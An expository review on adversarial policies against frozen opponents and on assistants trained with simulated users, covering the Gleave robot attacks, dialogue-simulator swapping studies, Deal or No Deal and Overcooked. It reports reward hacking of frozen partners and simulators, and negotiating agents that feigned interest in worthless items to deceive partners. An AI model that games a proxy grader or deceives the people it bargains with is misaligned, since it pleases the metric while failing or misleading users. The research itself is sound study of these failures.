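# Adversarial policies against fixed opponents, and what they imply for training AI systems on simulated users

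## How a frozen partner becomes part of the training environment

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that it repeats the actions that earned high rewards. Developers use it to train game players, robot controllers and conversational assistants. Many of these tasks need a second party: an opponent, a teammate, or a person with a question. Learning can take millions of rounds, far more than people are willing to do, so developers usually fill the second role with another program, called a frozen partner, which they leave unchanged while the first one learns.

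Training against a frozen partner can produce behaviour that works on that partner but hardly anywhere else. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated humanoid robot to keep another robot from reaching a finish line. It learned to lie on the ground in a contorted position and won 86% of its rounds without ever standing up, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant with a language model playing the user. The assistant's average score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the earlier version only 50.6% of the time, which is close to chance.

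One partner was an opponent and the other a customer, but the two training runs have the same mathematical form.

### Policies and games

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes. Today it is usually a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability that it picks $a$ in $s$. The value of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average,

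$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training is a search for the policy with the highest value.

A two-player Markov game adds a second set of actions and a second reward function. Both players act in each state, and the transition $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ depends on both actions. Player 1 receives $R_1$ and player 2 receives $R_2$. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, so that $R_2 = -R_1$. In the finish-line game, the state is the position and motion of both robots, and an action is a set of forces on one robot's joints.

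In a game of this kind, "the best policy for player 1" is undefined until we specify how player 2 plays. One way to do this is to freeze player 2's policy.

### From two players to one

Suppose player 2 follows a fixed policy $\pi_2$. Player 1 is in state $s$ and considers the action $a_1$. Player 2 will answer with each possible action $a_2$ with probability $\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)$, and each of those answers would send the game on to various next states with probabilities that $T$ supplies. Weighting by the first probability and adding up gives a transition function in which player 2's action no longer appears:

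$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2).$$

The reward goes the same way. Player 1's expected reward for $a_1$ is an average over what player 2 might do and where the game might go next:

$$\bar{R}_1(s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, R_1(s, a_1, a_2, s').$$

Once the partner is frozen, the learner's problem has one set of actions, one transition function and one reward function, so it is an ordinary Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states this as an exact result for any number of fixed partners. Gleave and colleagues used the two-player version to set up their robot experiments.

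The learner gets only samples from the combination of $\pi_2$ and $T$, so nothing in its data separates the rules of the game from the partner's behavior. If a running robot topples whenever its opponent lies in a certain pose, that fact is as dependable as gravity in the reduced problem, and a learning algorithm will use it in the same way. The learner does not need access to the partner's inner workings. The attackers in the robot experiments could observe their opponent's actions but not its network's weights.

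The reduction still works if the partner has a memory, provided the state includes the contents of that memory. If the learner cannot see them, the problem becomes partially observable, and the learner has to act on its best guess about the hidden part. However, the reduction requires the partner to stay fixed. A partner that is itself learning changes $T_1$ and $\bar{R}_1$ from one round to the next, and Garrido-Merchán points out that the standard guarantee no longer holds that a learning method such as Q-learning will settle on the best policy.

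Freezing the partner therefore turns a hard problem with a moving target into one that any single-agent method can handle. It is also often realistic. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. The agents in *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on simulated users, likewise trained against a frozen simulator.

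### Best response, exploitability and non-transitivity

The optimal policy in the reduced problem has an old name in game theory. It is a best response: the policy that earns the most against one given partner. Writing $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for what player 1 earns on average,

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

Under this definition, a best response does not need general skill. If exploiting a weakness in the partner earns more reward than playing well, the best response exploits it. In the literature on games, the frozen opponent is then called the victim, and the policy that beats it by causing its mistakes is called an adversarial policy.

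Exploitability measures how much can be gained this way. In a zero-sum game, it is how much more a best response to a policy earns than any strategy could earn against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, perfect play means choosing each sign a third of the time, and nobody can earn more than zero on average against it. A player who shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses to constant paper by an average of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 - 0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$ points a round, so the exploitability is 0.25. For a player who always shows rock, it is 1.

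In large games such as Go, which has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points, nobody can compute a best response exactly. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore froze the policy under test and used reinforcement learning and search to train a second policy to beat it. This gives a lower-bound estimate of the frozen policy's exploitability. They warn against reading too much into that number, because a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that resigns every game. A best response wins every time against both. They propose also looking at how much training it took to find the exploit.

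The definition assumes opposed interests, but an assistant and its user mostly want the same thing. In cooperative tasks, even an optimal partner may be exploitable. Gleave and colleagues mention this problem for driving and avoid it by studying only zero-sum games. With simulated users, the quantity to track is instead the gap between the reward a policy gets with the simulator and the reward it gets with people.

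In some games, the players don't fall into a single ranking where each beats everyone below, so a victory over one partner is not necessarily good evidence of skill. In these non-transitive games, A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C beats A, as with paper, rock and scissors. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts a game as non-transitive if it contains even one trio in which A beats B, B beats C, and A fails to beat C.

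In self-play, a common training method, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. The method relies on the assumption that a policy that beats its predecessor is also better against opponents in general. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) shows that this assumption fails in cyclic games, where an agent can keep beating its predecessors without improving overall. A frozen partner is the extreme case, since the learner collects evidence about only one opponent.

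### A conversation as a one-player problem

A user simulator is a program that plays the human's part in a conversation. User simulators predate today's language models. In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) built one for booking cinema tickets. They gave the usual reasons for wanting one, which are that recorded conversations cannot react to a new reply and that learning from scratch with real people would require far too many of them. Their simulator followed hand-written rules. Most current ones are language models, either general models instructed to act as a user (role-playing simulators) or models trained on what real users wrote (learned simulators).

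To see the conversation as a decision process, take the transcript so far as what the assistant observes. With $u$ for the user's messages and $a$ for the assistant's replies, it is $o_t = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t)$. The assistant's action is its next reply $a_t$. The simulator then produces a new message $u_{t+1}$, and the longer transcript is the next observation. The simulated user also has something the assistant cannot see, a goal $z$ written into its instructions. In Yao, Shinn and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, one such goal describes a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, and who is in debt, sad and very brief. From the assistant's side the transition is an average over the goals that fit the conversation so far:

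$$P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid o_t)\, \pi_{\text{user}}(u_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, z).$$

This is the formula for $T_1$ again, with a hidden memory. The only "physics" in a conversation is that each message joins the transcript, so nearly everything the assistant has to learn about its environment comes from $\pi_{\text{user}}$. The robot game differs because its transition function combines the victim's habits with gravity and friction, so even a policy that ignored the victim would need to learn how to move a body.

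The formula is the same for real users, but $\pi_{\text{user}}$ is different. Suh and colleagues say the difference is in how much the replies vary, because role-playing models answer so predictably that the transition is nearly deterministic, while people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. An assistant that trains only with role-playing models encounters a small part of the range of conversations it will later have.

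### Who gives the grade

So far the simulator has only supplied messages. Training also needs a reward, which need not come from the simulator. In *τ-bench*, a fixed rule gives the agent 1 if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. Suh and colleagues used two additional language models as judges. Each judge read the whole conversation and the user's hidden goal, then gave a score from 0 to 10. The reward was the average of the two scores.

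In other set-ups, the simulated user grades the assistant. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its travel-booking tasks, one language model both wrote the user's follow-up messages and produced the user's rating of the assistant, and training raised that rating.

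A simulator in that second role acts as a reward model, a learned function that stands in for human judgment and supplies the training score. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the usual form as a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers fit the network to human comparisons between responses so that it scores the preferred ones higher, then train the assistant to earn high scores from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls the resulting signal at best a proxy for what people want and says it is prone to overoptimisation, meaning that past some point the proxy score keeps rising while the true one does not.

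A simulator that only supplies messages is not necessarily safe from this. In the formula for $\bar{R}_1$, the expected reward is an average over what the partner does, so it depends on the partner's policy no matter who does the grading. A flaw in the simulator's messages can therefore raise the score even when the grader makes no mistakes.

### A worked example

*User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) describes a simulated shopper instructed to buy a good first espresso machine. The shopper accepts any reasonable machine if told that reviews call it a great entry-level choice. It has no reason to refuse, because it will never have to use the machine. The situation comes from the paper, but the numbers below are invented.

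An assistant that sells espresso machines can either pitch, which means recommending a machine at once with the line about reviews, or ask two questions, about budget and cleaning, and then recommend one. It earns 10 points for a completed sale and nothing for a refusal, and it loses 1 point per question for taking up the shopper's time. A till records the sales, so the grading is correct for both simulated and real shoppers. The simulated shopper always accepts the pitch and accepts a recommendation after questions 95% of the time. Real shoppers accept the pitch 30% of the time and a recommendation after questions 80% of the time.

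| Assistant's policy | With the simulated shopper | With real shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 1.00 × 10 = 10 | 0.30 × 10 = 3 |
| Ask, then recommend | 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 | 0.80 × 10 − 2 = 6 |

Pitching is the best response to the simulated shopper, but asking is the best response to real shoppers. Suppose the assistant pitches in a share $p$ of its conversations, and training raises $p$ from 0.2 to 1. Its average score in training is $7.5 + 2.5p$, which rises from 8 to 10, while its average score with real shoppers is $6 - 3p$, which falls from 5.4 to 3. A developer who looks only at the training curve would see steady progress and miss the decline with real shoppers.

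However, an inaccurate simulator can still train the right policy, as long as its errors don't change which policy earns the most. Asking earns 7.5 with the simulated shopper, so it would be the best response to that shopper too if the shopper accepted the pitch less than 75% of the time. A simulated shopper with an acceptance rate of 70% would therefore train the right policy, even though real shoppers accept only 30% of the time.

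Whether training finds errors of that size in practice is an empirical question, and researchers have worried about it for a decade. Li and colleagues warned in 2016 that agents could easily learn to exploit the loopholes of a learned simulator and appear better than they were. Lin and Tomlin made the stronger claim that, with enough scale, reinforcement learning will discover any trick that gets a simulated user to cooperate, even one that would not work on a human. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks for agents, calls this user-simulator hacking. The general claim at issue is that any fixed learned partner, whether an opponent, a teammate or a simulated user, acts as a reward model that a policy can exploit if it trains against that partner for long enough.

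## Before 2019: policies that worked only with the partner they trained with

Policies that worked only with their training partner appeared in spoken booking systems as early as 2005. That year, a group at Cambridge University trained versions of a flight-booking system with three different simulated callers, then tested them with the callers swapped. One version lost half its score. Researchers found comparable losses in negotiation and laser tag in 2017, and in a cooking game in 2019.

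### Why dialogue researchers simulated their users

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a person with a practical job, such as booking a flight or finding a restaurant. It has to fill a set of slots, such as the origin, destination, date and time of a flight, and at each turn it chooses which slots to ask about or confirm. According to *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), Levin and colleagues were the first to treat this choice as a Markov decision process, in 1997. A common reward is 20 points for a completed task, minus 1 for every turn, so the system scores highest by completing the task quickly.

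Learning from this reward took more conversations than developers had. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) puts a typical collection of recordings at around 1,000 dialogues and the number needed at around 10,000. Recording more was awkward because developers needed a working system before they could record people using it. A hidden human operator could play the system's part, but that was slow, and the recordings could end up resembling conversations between two people. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) adds that the best strategy is probably missing from the recordings anyway. Comparing training settings would also mean recruiting new people for every run.

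Researchers therefore used small sets of recordings to build programs that simulated users' replies. The first statistical simulator, which Eckert and colleagues published in 1997, estimated from recordings how often each kind of user reply followed each kind of system utterance, and replied in the same proportions. This "bigram" model's reply depends only on the system's last utterance, and the model has no goal, so it can ask for a flight to London and, two turns later, for one to Paris.

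### The agenda-based simulator

The simulator that Schatzmann and colleagues published in 2007 has a goal and a to-do list. It works with dialogue acts, which are utterances reduced to their meaning, so that *inform(area = central)* stands for any sentence asking for somewhere in the town centre. The state $S$ of the simulated user has two parts:

$$S = (A, G), \qquad G = (C, R).$$

The goal $G$ consists of constraints $C$, which describe the place the user wants, and requests $R$, which list what the user wants to find out about it. The program draws a goal at random at the start of each conversation. The agenda $A$ is a stack of dialogue acts that the user has yet to perform. At first it holds one *inform* act for each constraint, one *request* act for each item in $R$, and a goodbye at the bottom.

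On its turn, the simulator takes a random, usually small number of acts off the top of the stack and performs them. When the system replies, the simulator pushes new acts onto the stack and removes those that are no longer needed.

In the paper's example, the user wants a central bar that serves beer, and needs its name, address and phone number. The simulator takes the top two acts off its stack and asks for a bar serving beer. The system mistakes this for a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulator pushes "cheap" onto the stack and places a correction above it. It performs only the correction and leaves the price for the next turn. Once the system has named a cheap bar on the main square, the simulator drops the requests for name and address and keeps only the request for the phone number and the goodbye.

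The developers could set every probability in this scheme by hand, so they needed no recordings. They trained a policy on 60,000 simulated conversations, and its average reward levelled off after about 25,000. In 160 conversations with 40 people, the policy recommended a correct venue 145 times (90.6%), although the speech recogniser had a word error rate of almost 30%. A policy trained with a frozen partner made of hand-written rules therefore worked with people. Schatzmann and colleagues cautioned that the policy was not necessarily optimal, and they had no policy from another simulator to compare it with.

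*Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* reported a similarly small drop in 2016. Its search assistant succeeded in 80% of dialogues with the simulator and 74% of dialogues with people recruited from the authors' institutions, and the dialogues with people took more turns.

Agenda-based simulators, such as the cinema-ticket simulator of Li and colleagues, became the standard training partner for such systems. In *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, Keizer, Gasic and colleagues replaced some of the hand-set probabilities with estimates from real user data.

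### Swapping the simulators in 2005

Researchers in the early 2000s usually tested a strategy on the same simulator they had used to train it. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) objected that this amounts to testing on the training data, and set out to measure how much the choice of simulator mattered.

Three user simulators were fitted to 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and four hand-written travel-booking systems. The first was the bigram model. The second, the Levin model, restricted the bigram model to plausible pairs of system question and user reply. The third, the Pietquin model, also gave the simulated user a simple goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction.

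The task was to fill and confirm four slots for a single flight. Each slot could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives $3^4 = 81$ states. On each turn the system could ask for each slot, confirm it in passing, confirm it with a direct question, or leave it out. That makes $4^4 - 1 = 255$ possible turns, plus hanging up. Each strategy trained for 100,000 cycles, and extending this to a million did not change it. Given this and the small size of the problem, each strategy was probably close to a best response to its simulator.

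A strategy earned 25 points for each slot it filled and another 25 for each it confirmed, and lost 1 point for every system action. The bigram strategy scored 129.9 with the bigram simulator. The best of the four hand-written systems had scored 108.2 in its recorded conversations, so the usual test would have shown a 20% improvement. The bigram strategy scored 62.9 with the Pietquin simulator.

The drop came from the bigram strategy's habit of confirming a slot in passing, with a remark such as "flying to London" instead of the question "did you say London?", and then waiting for a reply. The bigram simulator had been fitted to recordings in which people spoke after turns containing a passing confirmation, usually because the same turn also contained a question. It therefore replied to passing confirmations even when they stood alone, and the strategy learned to rely on those replies. The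 Pietquin simulator seldom replied to them, so the strategy spent several turns waiting for a confirmation that did not come and was penalized for each turn.

Strategies trained with the two better simulators kept their scores when tested on the bigram simulator. Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that training with a good simulator can produce a strategy that generalises, and that testing on a poor one can fail to reveal a bad strategy.

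However, swapping simulators cannot reveal a flaw that all of them share. All three learned strategies opened by asking for all four slots at once, and on average they asked for more than 90% of the unknown slots in each state. The hand-written systems asked for 24% to 43%. A real caller who is asked four questions at once is more likely to be misheard or to hang up, but none of the simulators modelled this. Schatzmann and colleagues attributed part of the high scores to the simulators being too cooperative.

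They had no real callers to test with, so they used the old recordings. For each recorded conversation, they measured how closely the system's choices matched each learned strategy, then checked whether closer matches had earned higher scores. The correlation was strongest for the Pietquin strategy, at 0.28, followed by the Levin strategy at 0.21. The bigram strategy's correlation was only 0.16, too weak to rule out chance. This ranking matches the one from the swapping test. But the method provides little evidence about moves that no system in the recordings made, such as opening with four questions.

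### The same test with a neural simulator and real people

Cross-partner evaluation tests a policy with partners it did not train with. Kreyssig and colleagues took this method from the 2005 paper and added a test with people, which that paper lacked. They compared an agenda-based simulator with a neural network that learned to write users' replies from 1,609 conversations between people and a restaurant-finding system.

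The neural simulator also starts from a random goal, which may specify food, area and price range. If the system replies that no restaurant fits, the goal changes. The network generates each sentence from a summary of the conversation so far. It samples the words, so the same situation can produce different replies.

Kreyssig and colleagues trained five policies with each simulator, differing only in their random starting point, and tested each policy in 1,000 dialogues with each simulator. They did this after 1,000 training dialogues and again after 4,000. These are the average success rates:

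| Training partner | Training dialogues | Success with neural simulator | Success with agenda-based simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 1,000 | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Neural | 4,000 | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Agenda-based | 1,000 | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| Agenda-based | 4,000 | 45.5% | 99.5% |

A policy might do badly with a new partner because that partner is difficult for every policy, which can be checked by comparing the policies within one column of the table. That explanation fails here, since policies trained with the neural simulator succeeded with it 96.6% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the others. Part of the gap may still come from the form of the messages, because the agenda-based simulator outputs its meaning directly, while the neural one writes sentences that another program has to interpret.

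The neural simulator looks better in this comparison, but the policies trained with it showed a clearer sign of overfitting. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training dialogues, their success rate with the neural simulator rose from 95.4% to 96.6%, while their success rate with the agenda-based simulator fell from 97.3% to 94.0%. This drop occurred in all five runs. Kreyssig and colleagues suggested that the policies might be learning to exploit flaws in the neural simulator. Policies trained with the agenda-based simulator improved slightly with both simulators.

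The human test used two policies trained with each simulator: the one that did best when tested on the neural simulator and the one that did best when tested on the agenda-based simulator. People recruited online held 250 conversations with each policy and judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The policies trained with the neural simulator succeeded in 91.8% and 93.4% of conversations, and those trained with the agenda-based simulator in 90.0% and 88.5%. In both pairs, the policy that did better with people was the one that had done best on the simulator it had not trained with. The policy with the highest success rate, 93.4%, had trained for only 1,000 dialogues.

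That pattern supports using cross-partner evaluation to choose a policy, but the evidence is weak because the difference within each pair is only about four conversations in 250. The human test also shows that a low cross-partner score can overstate how badly a policy will do with people. The policy that reached 90.0% with people had reached only 71.5% with the neural simulator, although the tasks for people were somewhat easier because each had a solution.

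By the end of the decade the problem was widely known in the field. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, notes that policies overfitted to one simulator often fail with another or with people, and recommends starting with simulated users and then checking or refining the policy with real ones. Simulators have since moved to language models, but they still differ from real users. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing a person using a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users.

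### Negotiating against a frozen model

In dialogue systems of this kind, the policy usually chose only what to convey, and hand-written templates or a separate module produced the wording. In *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a neural network negotiated, choosing both what to convey and how to word it.

Two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each. An item may be worth a lot to one player and nothing to the other, so there is room for a good trade. If they fail to agree, both get zero. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 such negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but gave in too easily.

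Lewis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to raise the program's score in conversations with a second copy of itself. When both copies learned, their wording drifted away from human language, which the reward did not require. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze the second copy. After every four reinforcement updates, they also gave the learner one update on the human conversations to bring its wording back toward human language.

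These measures largely kept the language intelligible. The trained agent's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts human text, was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for the original. People could still negotiate with it, and few seemed to realise they were talking to a machine.

Lewis and colleagues also tested a form of planning. Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated five possible continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best average result. The model itself predicted the partner's replies in these simulations, so planning also depended on a model of the partner. The following table gives average points out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero.

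| Agent | With the frozen model | With people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points with the frozen partner but lowered it by 0.4 points with people. The agent that scored highest with the frozen partner, at 8.3, scored slightly lower with people than the agent that only imitated them.

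Lewis and colleagues attributed much of this to the trained agents' stubbornness. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The frozen model often gave in, but many people walked away with nothing instead. The agents also often opened a message with "deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. In the human recordings, such words usually ended the negotiation, so the agents may have learned to associate them with acceptance.

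Tough bargaining did earn more points when people stayed. In completed deals, the agent with both methods averaged 8.0 points, against 6.2 for the imitator. It also learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that it could "concede" it later, and at least one person accepted a deal on those terms. So the agents had learned some general negotiating skill along with their exploits. Lewis and colleagues presented the results as a gain over imitation, which is right for completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, only the agent that used planning alone beat the imitator.

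Freezing the partner had solved the problem of drifting language. It also gave the learner a partner that never lost patience.

### Joint-policy correlation

Games offer a cleaner way to measure how much a policy depends on its partner, because researchers can repeat training many times and swap partners between runs. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) did this with pairs of agents that learned simultaneously, each treating the other as part of its environment.

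They called the measure joint-policy correlation. Suppose a researcher trains two players together, and repeats this in $n$ separate runs that differ only in the random numbers at the start. Run $i$ produces a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. The researcher then freezes all the policies and lets every player 1 meet every player 2. The results fill an $n \times n$ matrix, in which the entry for row $i$ and column $j$ is the average combined reward when player 1 comes from run $i$ and player 2 from run $j$:

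$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_1^t + R_2^t\big).$$

Lanctot and colleagues averaged over $T = 100$ rounds. Entries on the diagonal come from partners that learned together, and all the others come from strangers. An invented example with three runs might look like this:

| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 1 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
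| Player 1 from run 2 | 16 | 28 | 18 |
| Player 1 from run 3 | 14 | 10 | 32 |

The diagonal average $\bar{D}$ is 30 and the average of the other entries, $\bar{O}$, is 15. The average proportional loss is

$$R_{-} = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}} = \frac{30 - 15}{30} = 0.5,$$

so these players would lose half their reward on meeting a stranger. If the policies had learned general skill, the loss would be close to zero.

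The main test was a game of laser tag on a grid. Each player sees a limited area, mostly in front, and can move, turn or fire a beam. Tagging the other player takes two hits, earns a point and sends the target to a new starting place. The target loses no points, so the players' combined reward is their total number of tags.

On the smallest map, partners that had trained together earned 30.44 points on average and those that had not earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The loss was 62.5% on a larger map and 71.7% on the largest, where the average fell from 20.15 to 5.71. Lanctot and colleagues connect the increase to how little of a large map each player can see. A player that cannot see its partner has to rely more on where it expects the partner to be, which it learned from only one partner.

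The loss was close to zero in two other games on similar grids, at 0.3% when the players collected apples and 2.2% when each had to reach a destination. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these tasks needed no coordination. So training with a single partner produces a policy that fails with others only when the reward depends on what the partner does.

The formula suits pairs of players in the same role, where one average is a fair summary, but it is less informative for simulated users. Applied to the success rates after 4,000 dialogues in Kreyssig and colleagues' study, it gives a loss of 29%, nearly all of which comes from the policies trained with the agenda-based simulator. Lanctot and colleagues recommend reporting a separate loss for each player in games with unequal roles. To reduce the loss, they also propose policy-space response oracles, a method that trains each new policy against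 a mixture of earlier ones.

### Cooking with people

The unfamiliar players in laser tag were programs from the same training process. People differ from such programs in more ways than the programs differ from one another. A few months after the robot experiments of Gleave and colleagues, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that the difference between people and programs matters most in cooperation.

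Self-play had produced agents that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games without ever training with humans. Carroll and colleagues used a small example to show why a human's mistakes help such an agent in a competitive game but can hurt it in a cooperative one. In the competitive game, an agent that chooses moves as if the human will play perfectly picks the move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the same kind of agent picks the move that gives both players 8 points if the human plays perfectly, but both get only 1 if the human makes a mistake.

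The experiments used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They have 400 time steps to serve as many soups as they can. The five kitchen layouts include a narrow ring where the cooks can block each other and a divided kitchen where neither can finish a soup alone.

For each layout, Carroll and colleagues kept between 12 and 17 recordings of two people playing together. They split these in half and trained a small network on each half to predict what a person would do next. One network became the training partner, and the other, called the proxy human, stood in for a real person in tests.

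They then compared agents with different training partners:

- the self-play agent trained with itself;
- the population agent trained within a group of agents, whose worst members the program regularly replaced with altered copies of the best;
- the human-aware agent began with self-play and gradually switched to the frozen model of human players.

For the human-aware agent, the frozen model's moves became part of the environment, just as in the reduction from two players to one.

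The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents of their own kind. With the proxy human, their scores dropped so far that they struggled to match the network that only imitated people. The human-aware agent did better than both but fell short of an agent that had trained with the proxy human itself. Although the two models of human play came from halves of the same small set of recordings, moving from one to the other still lowered the score somewhat.

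The same mismatch hurt a planning program more. The program calculated nearly optimal moves by treating its model of its partner as exact, and it did well when the model was correct. When it planned for the first human model and played with the second, it got stuck in loops. To keep the calculation manageable, Carroll and colleagues had removed all randomness from the human models, which may have made the loops more likely.

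Next, 60 people recruited online each played all five layouts with one of the three learning agents. The human-aware agent earned more than the other two in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over both was statistically significant. In some layouts it did better with a person than two people did together.

The advantage was smaller than with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people adapt. The self-play agent always took the same route after picking up a soup, even if someone stood in the way, and players learned to step aside, which the frozen models could not do. A cross-partner test with frozen partners can therefore overstate a failure, as it may have done for the restaurant policies in 2018.

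The self-play agent seemed to have learned habits that worked only with its training partner. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only the top one, and would wait there for a soup while the human filled the bottom pot. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play and population agents moved as if everyone would walk round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and often adapted to the route the person chose.

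These results complicate the claim that a policy will exploit any fixed learned partner. The human-aware agent trained with a frozen model of human players built from a handful of recordings, yet real people did better with it than with agents that had never trained on human behaviour. But Carroll and colleagues also saw signs of exploitation in one layout, where the agent left most of the hard work to its simulated teammate. They warned that a model which only imitates people becomes unreliable in situations missing from its recordings, and that reinforcement learning will exploit this. They suggested, among other things, periodically collecting new games between people and the current agent and retraining the human model on them.

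They considered another explanation for the agent's success. Its training partner behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so the agent may have met a wider range of situations, whether or not they resembled human play. They thought this unlikely, because the population agent should have had the same benefit and did badly, but they did not rule it out. Later work with the same game gives some support to each side. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on deliberately varied ways of playing did better with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with a varied pool of partners, all pursuing the highest score, and that kept adding onions when a person decided to make only tomato soup.

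## 2019: simulated athletes beaten by opponents that fall over

Booking systems, negotiators and simulated cooks had all picked up partner-specific habits by accident, but Gleave and colleagues set out to produce such habits deliberately. They froze simulated athletes that another team had trained, then trained new opponents solely to beat them. The new opponents beat most of the athletes, usually while on the ground.

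### The victims and their games

Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had trained the athletes and published them in 2018. Each was a neural network that controlled a jointed body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. At every time step it received the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The athletes had trained in pairs by self-play for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps, each facing randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. They could still be exploited, even though they had trained entirely against opponents that were also trained to win.

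Gleave and colleagues used four of the games:

- *You Shall Not Pass* is the finish-line game, played by a runner and a blocker. There was one victim, the runner.
- *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed near the goal. The three victims were all kickers.
- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids meet on a round arena, and a player wins by still standing after the other has fallen. There were three victims.
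- *Sumo Ants* has the same rules but four-legged bodies. There were four victims.

A blocker or goalkeeper can win just by making the victim fail, but a sumo wrestler also has to stay up. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2020), Gleave said that early experiments had worked better with the goalkeeper as the adversary. He suspected that an adversarial kicker would be harder to train, because it would have to make the goalkeeper fail and then score.

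In the original sumo games, a match was a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues changed this rule to give the win to the player still standing, so that an adversary could win without contact.

### Training the adversary

The attackers had black-box access to the victim, so they could play against it as often as they liked but could not look inside its network. Because the victim was frozen, a single-agent algorithm was enough. They chose proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

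The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It got no separate reward for confusing the victim or for standing up. Training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points, kept the best one and tested it over 1,000 games.

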